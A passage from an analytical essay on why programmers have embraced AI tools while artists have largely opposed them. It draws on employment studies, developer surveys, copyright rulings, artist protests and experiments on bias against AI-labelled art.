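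Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs less often than before, so there is no sign that companies were dismissing them in large numbers. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on the use of its Claude models, people mostly hand whole tasks over to AI. In occupations where people mostly work through tasks with the model, there was no similar decline among young workers, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly.

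Autor and Thompson had expected AI to lower entry-level wages in software, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between workers more and less exposed to AI. Young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time, possibly because companies had stopped hiring for their lowest-paid engineering jobs. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income.

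The researchers tested several other explanations by comparing the groups of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Before any adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed.

- Allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the difference at 17.8 points.
- Leaving out all computer occupations also changed almost nothing. In the slightly larger sample used for this test, the difference went from 19.3 to 19.0 points.
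- Allowing for how many workers in each occupation have degrees cut the difference to 9.1 points. Pandemic disruption to education may have harmed young graduates' prospects, or AI may simply be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

The second test makes it unlikely that a slump in technology hiring produced the whole result. It also means that the 19 per cent figure mainly reflects other occupations, so it is a poor measure of how much AI has hurt young programmers.

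The timing weakens the case that AI caused the early part of the decline. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) allowed for each firm's overall growth in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the decline became notable only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall, and that the "precipitous decline" among young software developers has various causes. A return to normal after the pandemic boom in exposed occupations can't explain the later decline, because these occupations had lost their advantage by late 2022 and then fell about another 17 points.

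Another weakness is that the sample contains few very small firms and, because it follows a fixed set of companies, misses jobs at new ones. In the American Community Survey, a much more representative government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The gaps are much closer in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work (21 and 23 points). Young programmers could therefore face a serious problem even if the national effect is smaller.

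### Freelance programmers lost work as well

Freelance programmers face much the same risk as illustrators. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job posts on a large international freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 per cent compared with posts for jobs that relied more on manual skills. Posts for writing fell most, by about 30 per cent, while posts for software, website and app development fell by about 21 per cent. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent.

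These results weaken the claim that AI replaced artists but only helped programmers. Job posts for freelance programmers had fallen at a similar rate by mid-2023, about two years before coding agents became everyday products. Someone who needed only a short script could already get one from ChatGPT.

The estimates of 21 and 17 per cent cover different technologies and periods, so the difference between them doesn't show that programmers suffered more than artists. Job posts are also an imperfect measure of income. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one. Developer vacancies on Indeed were falling sharply in the same months, so the slump in the technology industry may explain some of the fall in coding posts.

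The study suggests that how people sell their work matters more than their profession. This means part of the substitution argument still holds, because many illustrators work on commission, while most software engineers have salaries. Buyers may have replaced freelancers at similar rates in both fields and still harmed a much larger proportion of artists.

### Fewer students and more people working alone

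Fewer American students are studying computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, reported that enrolment in computer and information science fell in a year by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges and 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges. Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 10.4 per cent. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2 per cent at four-year colleges, so students were choosing other subjects rather than avoiding college.

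*As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* had already reported a 7.7 per cent fall in computer science enrolment at four-year colleges in autumn 2025. Together with the latest figure, that is a drop of about 19 per cent in two years, though both figures are preliminary estimates. The article mentions layoffs and AI as likely reasons, but notes that the data don't show the cause and that computer science has had booms and slumps before.

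The latest boom in computer science enrollment was large. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell within a year to 555, still nearly twice the 2015 number.

Enrolment is better evidence of what students expect than of what AI has done. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 won't need a job until 2030. They may be worried about AI agents, or they may have seen an older sibling struggle to find work in 2023, when interest rates were probably a bigger problem than AI. Some students have also moved to neighbouring subjects. National Student Clearinghouse reports rapid growth in data science and data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Those subjects also involve a lot of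 programming, so students who choose them are unlikely to think AI is about to make programming skills worthless.

More programmers may be working for themselves. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 10.5 per cent of the 21,115 people who answered a question about their organisation's size chose "just me", up from 3.9 per cent a year earlier. Stack Overflow interprets this as a move into freelancing and self-employment, and suggests that AI agents make it easier to work alone.

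But Stack Overflow says in its announcement of the results that about the same percentage of respondents as before described themselves as freelance, contracting or self-employed. Both figures can be right only if people who already worked for themselves became more likely to work without partners or staff, or to describe their work that way. An AI agent could well replace a freelancer's junior partner. The survey may also have reached different people.

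Even a real increase would be hard to interpret, because an engineer who left a good job to build a product with a team of agents would give the same survey answer as one who took small contracts after eight months of failed applications. The first case would suggest that AI complements engineers' work. Stack Overflow has heard anecdotes of that kind, but its announcement also mentions people who stay "Open to Work" on LinkedIn for months.

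### Did approval fall as the risk rose?

The timing of changes in the job market and in programmers' attitudes gives little support to the idea that programmers liked AI because their jobs were safe. If that were the reason, they should have liked it less as those jobs became harder to get.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers favourable towards AI tools | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Programmers who did not see AI as a threat to their job | 68% | 64% | – |
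| Employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations | – | 15% (July) | 19% (June) |

Programmers' approval of AI fell in 2025, after the gap for young workers had opened. But it fell by 12 points, while the share who felt their jobs were safe from AI fell by only 4, so most of the drop in approval must have had another cause. Programmers complained that year about AI-generated code that was almost right, which is a more likely cause. The following year, the gap widened and approval rose slightly. Three annual surveys, with some changes to the questions, aren't conclusive, but they make it unlikely that fear for jobs was the main influence on programmers' opinions.

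Seniority may explain why the risk to jobs had so little effect on programmers' opinions of AI. People trying to enter the profession lost the most, and they are a small part of any survey of programmers. If they were a tenth of respondents and their approval fell by 20 points, that alone would lower overall approval by only 2 points. Most of the others have jobs, and many have become more productive. People still learning to program did turn against AI more sharply in 2025, though they were no more worried about jobs than before.

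Some of the unhappiest people may also be missing from the survey. Someone who never got a first programming job, or who retrained as a nurse, has little reason to answer Stack Overflow's questions. Their absence could account for the whole two-point increase in approval between 2025 and 2026. If 60 of 100 programmers are favourable and three of the others leave the profession, approval rises to 60 out of 97, or 62 per cent, without anyone changing their mind.

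Pressure from employers probably has more effect on whether engineers use AI than on whether they approve of it. Stack Overflow says everybody is being asked to "get onboard or get left behind", and 79 per cent of those learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills. An engineer can use a tool because the boss requires it and still criticise it in a survey the boss will never see. But people who have to use a tool every day also get better at it, and may come to like it as a result.

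The risk of losing a job could make a programmer more enthusiastic about AI. If a company plans to keep eight of its ten engineers, each of the ten has a reason to use a coding agent better than their colleagues do, although the whole team might be safer if nobody used one. An illustrator whose client has started generating pictures has much less to gain from learning to use the image generator.

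## Consent, credit and the use of existing work for training

Many artists would object to image generators even if they had never lost a commission, because companies trained the generators on their pictures without asking. Companies didn't ask programmers before training coding tools on their code either. Artists are much more likely than programmers to call the practice theft, although programmers went to court first. A group of them sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, two months before three illustrators sued the makers of image generators.

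In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 98 per cent of respondents thought companies should need permission before training on copyrighted illustrations. 新京报 reports that they also wanted payment, labels on generated content and more openness about training data. In the Association of Photographers' survey, according to Videomaker, 98.4 per cent of respondents wanted compensation and 85.3 per cent wanted training to be opt-in by default. The illustrators' questionnaire mentioned unauthorised use before its first question, which could have influenced the answers, but it can't have produced 98 per cent agreement in a divided profession.

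Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed a broader sample for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* and got milder answers. Their 459 respondents, surveyed in 2023, were self-described artists, about half of them recruited through a commercial survey panel. Eighty per cent thought developers should have to disclose the pictures they train on, but 45 per cent considered AI art a positive development, and about half said they needed no payment for the use of their work. When asked what would be fair, the largest group (23 per cent) said they didn't need to profit themselves but didn't want for-profit companies to profit from their art.

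### Sharing code and showing pictures

Programmers who publish open-source code give strangers permission in advance to use it. As Judge Eric Miller explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), much of the public code on GitHub carries a licence that lets other developers use or change it on certain conditions. One of the most common is attribution, which requires every copy to include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. The widely used MIT licence requires little else. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a product built from the licensed code to offer the product's source code on the same terms.

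A programmer who chooses the MIT licence has already agreed that a bank may build on the code and pay nothing. Training a model on that code can look like one more reuse. The programmer may mind losing the credit, but a salaried engineer doesn't depend on it for income. Engineers also write most of their code for employers, who own it, so they have less reason to feel that an AI company took something from them personally.

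An illustrator who posts a picture on ArtStation gives no such permission. Illustrators post there to attract commissions, and copyright gives them the exclusive right to copy and adapt their work. A publisher might pay to print a picture on one book cover, and pay again to use it on a poster. AI companies paid nothing to train on these pictures, a use few artists had thought to price, and then sold a tool that competes for the same commissions.

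Artists borrow from each other too. Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026). About half took part in fan communities, where people draw and write about characters that someone else owns, seldom asking the owner first. It seems inconsistent to do this and then demand that AI companies ask permission.

But fan communities have their own customs. Many are non-commercial, and members make things for one another, which is closer to open source than to publishing. Someone can accept borrowing in that setting and still object when a company takes the same pictures to build a product. The most popular answer in Lovato and colleagues' survey was much the same. Taylor and colleagues point out that online platforms have long enforced copyright strictly for powerful corporations, at the expense of independent artists.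 An artist who lost a fan drawing to a studio's takedown notice has some reason to resent an AI company that copied millions of pictures without asking.

### Imitating an artist's style

Style imitation means generating new work in the recognisable manner of a particular artist. A model trained on captioned pictures learns which shapes, colours and textures tend to accompany an artist's name, so a user can request any subject in that artist's manner. If the model can't already imitate an artist, someone can train it further on a few dozen of the artist's pictures, as a Reddit user did with Hollie Mengert's.

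Copyright generally doesn't prevent people from imitating an artist's style, because it protects particular works and not ideas or methods. Suppose an illustrator is known for foxes in raincoats, drawn with heavy ink outlines and pale washes. Copying one of the foxes infringes the copyright, but using the same outlines and washes for a badger at a bus stop probably doesn't, whether someone draws the badger or generates it. An imitation can still infringe if it reproduces so many details of one picture that a court treats it as a copy.

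There is a good reason for the rule that no one can own a style. Artists learn by imitation, and if the first person to paint in a certain style owned it, most of the people they could sue would be other artists. But the rule was easier to accept when imitation took years of practice. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) describes an image generator called DreamUp that could make three pictures in a minute, for an average of less than ten cents a prompt. A client who likes an illustrator's style but doesn't want to pay the illustrator's fee can now get something close to it almost immediately.

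Programmers face no close equivalent. Engineers have coding habits that their colleagues recognise, but customers never see them, and companies rarely hire an engineer for a distinctive style. An engineer therefore loses very little if a model learns to imitate that style.

### What the courts have decided

When artists accuse AI companies of theft, they may mean any of three acts, which the law treats separately:

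- The company acquires copies of existing works. It may buy them, collect them from public web pages or download them from a pirate site.
- The company trains a model, and copies the works again in the process.
- The finished model produces something very close to a particular work.

In the United States, companies defend training as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the defendant copied, and how the copying affects the original's market.

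Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training in June 2025, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. The judge also held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the library held more than seven million books and that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Anthropic was therefore paying for how it had acquired the books. On the judge's reasoning, it could have bought the same books and trained on them without asking the writers.

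In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers lost mainly because they offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. The judge thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. This argument, called market dilution, should interest illustrators more than the piracy argument. In the stock-image market that Goldberg and Lam studied, for instance, sales of pictures made without AI fell substantially after AI-generated ones arrived. Law360's *IP Notebook* still describes the theory as unsettled.

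Rights holders won a more recent case, but the ruling may not help artists much. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS, a defunct start-up that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival research tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately.

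Those suits include the combined litigation against OpenAI in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued there in October that a robust market for AI training licences already exists, so the court should count lost licence fees as harm. It also argued that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If the court accepted the argument about licences, each licensing deal an AI company signed would make it harder for other AI companies to argue that they needn't pay.

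### The programmers' case and the artists' case

The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* complained mainly about missing credit. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word, without the names, notices and licence terms that came with it. They relied on an American law against removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, from a work.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected this claim. It held that Copilot doesn't remove a notice from an existing copy, because it creates a new work that never contained one. The programmers also wanted to argue that the companies had broken the law by feeding the code into the models. The judges refused to consider this because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains, the programmers had not given enough notice that they meant to pursue it.

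The reasoning will seem odd to anyone who cares about credit, since the author goes uncredited whether a tool reproduces code without the name or deletes the name afterwards. The ruling didn't settle two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. It also didn't decide whether training on open-source code is fair use, because none of the three remaining claims was for copyright infringement.

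The ruling may also make it harder for musicians to demand credit. One day later, Anthropic cited it against music publishers with a claim under the same law, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers' case, which concerns song lyrics, also involves fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery".

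The artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is much further from a decision. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed it in January 2023 as a class action, hoping to represent other artists too. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that copyright claims are proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The judge has set no trial date and has postponed until 29 September 2027 the hearing on whether the case can continue as a class action and whether he can decide it without a trial.

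The artists are also suing Midjourney under the Lanham Act, which deals with trademarks and false endorsement. Copyright does not protect a style, so an artist may be unable to stop a company from imitating theirs, but the Act may let them stop it from using their name to advertise the imitation.

Photographers have also sued. In California, a car photography company has accused Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images won a narrow victory over Stability AI. The High Court found trademark infringement in some of the generated images, as Mills notes, but rejected the claim that the model was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

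### Music licences and the musicians behind them

Music has moved faster because a few companies control most commercially successful recordings. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued the companies behind the song generators Suno and Udio for training on the labels' recordings without permission, and both companies pleaded fair use. An AI company can settle with most of the record industry by negotiating with three firms. Settling with the world's illustrators would be much harder because no small group of companies controls most of their work.

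The agreements of late 2025 changed how the generators could operate as well as who received money. Universal and Udio agreed to a new subscription service that would be trained on licensed music and would keep generated songs within the service. Warner and Suno agreed to replace Suno's existing models with licensed ones and to let artists choose whether users could generate music with their names and voices. The dispute continues, and Universal and Sony companies filed a new suit in September 2026.

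A record label can license AI training that was previously unlicensed, and it can do so without asking the musicians on the recordings. A session guitarist who wanted to be asked may therefore be as angry after the deal as before it. Musicians' share of the money is a separate dispute.

### Artists who stopped posting

Some artists have acted on their objections to training, as well as stating them in surveys. DeviantArt, one of the largest sites for sharing art, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022 and by default opted every picture on the site into the training data. Most of its artists had expressed no concern about earlier image generators, according to Lin. After the launch, many closed their accounts or stopped posting. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days, but artists continued to object.

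Lin compared digital artists, whose work the generator could imitate, with people who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts. All of them had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work, and none used AI. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21 per cent less than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend.

Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram, and the digital artists among them cut back only on DeviantArt. If the only cause had been discouragement over competition from AI, they should have posted less on both sites. Lin found no sign that generated pictures had drawn viewers away from artists who didn't use AI. The artists may have wanted to keep new work out of the training data, or to punish a site that they felt had betrayed them. Protest was probably a large part of the reason, since the drop in posting outlasted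 a default that DeviantArt had abandoned within two days.

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* uses two Chinese art sites to separate the effect of an image generator from the effect of what artists infer from its launch. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched a generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art.

Lofter's launch gave users a tool that could fill the site with generated pictures, and it also signalled to artists that the site's owners favoured AI. Either could have driven artists away. Graffiti Kingdom's ban signalled the opposite without introducing any tool, so the rise in activity there can't be a reaction to a tool's features. Lofter later withdrew its generator, and artists who had left only because of the tool should then have come back. But Lin cites an earlier study by Huang, Fu and Ghose, who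 found that artists published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works after the launch and that the reduction persisted after the generator was withdrawn. The researchers who compared the two sites conclude that artists were responding largely to what each policy signalled about the site's commitment to human creators and the competition they would face in future.

This evidence doesn't fully separate objections about consent from other concerns. A ban also keeps out generated pictures that would compete for attention, and an artist who has moved their followers to another site may not bother to return. The creators who cut back most on Lofter included popular ones and those who already posted elsewhere. In their posts, creators complained of copyright infringement, but also of low quality and the risk that AI would replace them.

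Better evidence about consent comes from the stock-image site Unsplash, where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In 2020 the site released 25,000 of these pictures for AI research. Lin reports that Peukert and colleagues found that photographers whose pictures were included then cut their uploads by 40 per cent and were more likely to leave the site. This was two years before the public had image generators, so these photographers can't have been reacting to lost commissions. Many seem to have felt that training was different from the free reuse they had agreed to.

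PetaPixel reports that the number of pictures publicly visible on the websites of members of Britain's Association of Photographers also fell by 46 per cent in a year. The association attributes this mainly to fear of scraping, the automatic copying of pictures from web pages. As with the association's figures for licensed pictures, part of the fall may come from a change in which members answered the survey.

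### Programmers who object, and generators trained with permission

If the lack of consent explains artists' hostility, programmers who think AI companies broke their licences should be hostile too, and some are. In 2024 the operating-system project NetBSD began to presume that generated code was "tainted", because nobody could be sure whose licence it might breach. Other projects restricted AI for a different reason, after complaints about poor contributions. Also in 2024, some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their own answers after the company made a deal with OpenAI. They had published those answers under a licence that allowed reuse with credit, so their protest resembled the artists' revolt on DeviantArt, on a smaller scale.

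Many programmers worry about credit, but this seldom turns them against AI tools. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, about 65 per cent of those who answered a question on ethics were worried about missing or incorrect attribution, while 72 per cent of respondents viewed AI tools favourably. Some of programmers' traditional allies even welcomed the defeat of the GitHub plaintiffs. In Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, called it a "big win" for programmers. The group had opposed the claim because it feared a new source of copyright liability.

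Programmers who use the GNU licence have a stronger grievance than those who ask only for credit, since companies might use their code to build closed products. But a licence only grants permission, so if a court decides that training is fair use, an AI company never needed one and isn't bound by its conditions. Programmers who wanted their code to stay open would then have no more control over training than illustrators who wanted to be asked.

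Some artists object to AI training even when the developer has a licence to use their work. Adobe launched its Firefly image generator in 2023 and said it had trained the model on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and work whose copyright had expired. Some contributors to the stock library complained because they had accepted its terms before image generators existed and had never expected Adobe to use their pictures this way. Adobe paid them a bonus but gave them no chance to refuse the use of their pictures for training.

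Firefly also didn't noticeably soften illustrators' opinions. It had been available for more than two years when Jiang and colleagues began their survey, and nearly all the artists they surveyed still disliked generative AI. Some may have doubted Adobe's account of the training data, or been thinking only of Midjourney. But even when a generator is trained with permission, illustrators can lose commissions to it and a company profits from it. Many of the artists Lovato and colleagues surveyed cared more about a company profiting than about payment.

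A better test would be to ask the same artists about two generators that made equally good pictures at the same price, one trained on scraped work and the other on work by artists who had agreed and been paid. The revolt on DeviantArt suggests they would prefer the second, but the complaints about Firefly suggest that many still wouldn't like it much.

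## What the work means to the people who do it, and what audiences want

An illustrator who dislikes even a generator trained with permission may simply like drawing. The generator takes over the drawing, and paying for the training pictures doesn't change that. A programmer who hands a task to a coding agent also gives up making something, but may only have wanted a working program.

### Caring about the making or the result

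This explanation has four premises:

1. People object to a machine doing a task if they value doing it themselves, or being known as the person who did it. If they only want the result, they are glad of the help.
2. Most programmers value what a program does and see writing code as the way to get it.
3. Most artists value making the picture or song and being its author.
4. Audiences reinforce both attitudes, because they care who made a picture but not who wrote the code behind an app.

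Surveys of programmers provide some evidence that people want to keep the tasks they enjoy. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 481 programmers, who were most willing to let AI do the activities they enjoyed least, such as writing tests. They were least willing to give up building new features, which they enjoyed most. This counts against the claim that programmers only want the result, since building features is central to their job. But they may enjoy it because they get a new feature at the end, rather than because they like writing the code.

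*The AI art discourse and programming*, an undated essay by a programmer, argues that code is good if it works and colleagues can read and maintain it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Most programs consist largely of other people's code, so few programmers could claim to have made the whole thing. The essay adds that programmers still have to test, deploy and monitor code after writing it, whereas an artist who finishes a picture is done.

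Authorship matters more in arguments about art than in arguments about software. Heydon (2026) argues in *The AI Artist Paradox* that nobody becomes an artist by writing prompts. In Heydon's view, if the generator is only a tool, the artist is whoever built it, and the user is a customer. If the generator makes creative decisions, then it is the artist, and the user has merely commissioned a picture. This goes too far, because similar reasoning would credit a camera's engineers with every photograph taken with it. A user's claim to a picture surely depends on how many of the decisions the user made. Still, the argument does show that choosing a picture is a different activity from making one, and an illustrator might miss the making even though a client doesn't.

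### "Programming Isn't Special"

In *Programming Isn't Special* (9 October 2026), the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz rejects the whole contrast, arguing that people exaggerate how exalted art is and overlook how expressive code can be.

Lefkowitz borrows an example from the art critic John Berger. An art historian had written ecstatically about a group portrait, but the painting existed because some officials wanted a portrait and a poor old painter needed the money. Lefkowitz writes that most visual art is advertising and most live music is background music in bars. Novelists and advertising copywriters use many of the same skills, and several famous writers did both jobs.

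Lefkowitz's example from code is Deferred, his best-known invention. Programmers whose code sent requests to other computers had to attach two extra functions to every request, one for success and one for failure. This worked, but Lefkowitz found it ugly and tedious, so he designed Deferred to be more pleasant to use. Other programmers adapted the idea, and a descendant of it is now part of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Lefkowitz calls Deferred a poem, though not necessarily a great one, and concludes that people who think AI shouldn't make art should also object to AI writing programs.

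The essay makes a good case that code and art are not different in kind. But the explanation depends only on programmers and artists thinking of their work differently, and Lefkowitz's own story suggests that they do. As a teenager he called himself a "code poet" in his email signature but removed it after people mocked him, whereas an illustrator would not have been mocked for signing emails as an artist.

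Lefkowitz's point about routine work also helps explain why the broader surveys of creative workers found so much AI use, since many commercial designers may feel no more attached to their output than a programmer does to a payroll system. He is less convincing when he says programmers hate AI and use it out of resignation. Most respondents to Stack Overflow's survey liked the tools, although many were unhappy at work.

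*Programmers and artists share the same fight against generative AI*, written in May 2026, also treats programming as an art. Its author says code can be beautiful without being useful, and cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*. The author wants the two groups to work together, but accepts that artists have reason to see the people who built AI as adversaries.

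The essay is most useful on how outsiders react. The author's friends understand why artists are angry. They feel some sympathy for programmers over layoffs but are otherwise indifferent to them, and some see programmers as expensive intermediaries that businesses no longer need. If these reactions are typical, programmers who mourn their craft can expect much less public support than illustrators with similar feelings.

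### Programmers who miss writing code

Orchard (2026), in *Grief and the AI Split*, divides programmers into "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people". Before AI nobody could tell them apart, because both wrote code by hand all day. Now the make-it-go people are happy to direct a machine, while the craft-lovers feel robbed. Orchard, who learned to program at seven because he wanted to make things happen on a screen, is one of the make-it-go people. He worries about the web and his career but doesn't miss typing code.

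He contrasts himself with Nolan Lawson, who wrote of missing the feeling of moulding code like clay and the pride of having made something. In a separate essay, *The diminished art of coding*, Lawson describes programmers who sound very much like illustrators. He worries that many of his generation got their artistic "fix" from their jobs, which have now become an assembly line.

It is hard to say how many programmers feel this way. Orosz and Nilsson (2026) drew on more than 900 survey responses from readers of their software newsletter and concluded that AI amplifies tendencies engineers already had, so the same tool delights some and frustrates others. This supports Orchard's idea, but the survey can't show how large each group is because it covered only newsletter readers who chose to respond.

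Between June and September 2026, Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, most of them software engineers, to rate 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Participants reported that with AI they had less deep focus and less control over the code and its design, talked less with colleagues about technical problems, and switched tasks more often. The differences for writing and fixing code were small.

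These changes were larger among people with at least five years' experience. That could mean veterans have lost more, but 12 of the 14 less experienced participants had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they had little basis for comparison. The sample was also small and came from one university and online forums.

Well-known programmers describe the same loss. In interviews cited by *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), Keith Adams compared directing agents to being an air-traffic controller, with constant interruptions instead of deep immersion in a problem. Kent Beck agreed that something real had been lost, but said that more gets done.

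Losing a valued part of the job doesn't necessarily make people oppose AI. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. Some felt that their work had lost meaning and that they were no longer craftspeople, yet the researchers found little opposition to AI itself. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and set expectations for how much staff should use the tools, so some employees may have kept their objections to themselves. But if even some of those who felt this loss really didn't oppose AI, grief over a craft is not enough to explain the artists' hostility.

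Other programmers enjoy the new way of working. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, experienced developers rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6 on average. One said it was like discovering computers again. Orchard found that the puzzles had moved from individual lines of code to the design of the whole system. An illustrator who types a prompt and picks from four pictures has fewer puzzles left to solve.

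### Chinese painters who changed their minds

Artists' feelings about making pictures can change too. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), Meng, Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed a group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. The group began with 11 professionals, who worked at game studios, publishers and design firms, and six hobbyists. In the surveys, the painters rated their agreement with each statement on a scale from 0 to 10.

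| Average rating | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In 2021 the painters treated image generators as toys, and hardly any used them for work. A year later generated pictures filled their social media feeds, and the painters called them garbage. One said that real art carries traces of the artist's struggle. The pictures then improved, and painters began using AI for backgrounds, reference images and rough sketches to show clients. Their fear that AI would make everyone's work look alike fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024.

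The behaviour of colleagues and clients also mattered. In 2022 one painter felt out of touch because colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat. By 2024, according to another painter, clients might ask why a concept sketch *hadn't* been made with AI.

By 2025 some of the enthusiasm had worn off. A game artist who used to finish one concept drawing a week could now make three a day, for almost the same salary. Other artists had settled on doing part of each picture themselves. One sketched by hand, had AI add the colour, then corrected and refined the result. Another always drew the character's face.

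The study is too small to represent Chinese painters, and its records are inconsistent. Meng and colleagues report 13 participants in the last two years, but their averages are consistent with 14, and they quote one painter in 2025 whom they list as having left after 2022. But dropouts can't explain the overall change. Even if everyone who left had stayed and answered 0 in 2024, the average would still have been above 6.

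These painters cared about making pictures by hand, yet most came to accept AI, so caring about the process doesn't by itself determine how artists react. The professionals ended up more positive than the hobbyists, at about 8 against 6. That comparison rests on only eight people, but it fits the explanation well, because hobbyists paint mainly for the pleasure of painting, while professionals also have deadlines.

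### The same work with a different label

If audiences care who made a picture, they should value it less when they think a machine made it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 pictures, half of them labelled at random as AI-made. On average, people rated pictures 0.18 points lower when they were labelled AI-made, and thought they looked less skilful and, above all, less expensive.

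The standardised effect, *d*, was 0.51. This is the average difference between a person's two sets of ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. If the differences followed a bell curve, about seven in ten participants gave lower ratings to the pictures labelled AI-made, so a small penalty can be very common.

*Defending humankind* found the same bias in four experiments with 1,708 people, who saw work as less creative and felt less awe at it when it was labelled AI-made. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) combined the results of many such studies. The label had a small effect on how people perceived colours and shapes and how much they liked a picture, and a moderate effect on how much meaning they found in it.

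The size of the penalty varied a lot. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was weaker among younger people and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, which may provoke more hostility than a painter who used AI for part of a picture would.

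For creative writing, though, a human collaborator did not improve ratings. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans with 27,491 participants. Readers gave lower ratings to poems and stories they believed AI had written, and were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool. The researchers tried many ways to remove the penalty, including giving the AI a human name, but none worked reliably. Their best explanation was that readers thought the writing less authentic.

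The results for music are mixed. *AI composer bias* (2022) reported that people liked music less if they thought AI had composed it. He and Sun (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* and noted that this bias was clearer for classical music than for electronic music, which people partly expect to be machine-made. In another of the studies, 120 people rated the same piano recordings lower when they believed an AI piano was playing. Wu and Holmes (2026) found that listeners imagined fewer stories to accompany instrumental music they believed was AI-generated, even when a person had composed it.

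Other researchers found no penalty for labelling music as AI-made. Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, describes an experiment in which 64 students in Singapore heard eight AI-generated pop songs, half labelled as human compositions and half as AI-made. The students liked both groups of songs equally and reported more positive emotions for those labelled AI-made. Metacreation's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music* summarises a 2023 experiment that also found no bias after listeners learned which excerpts a computer had composed.

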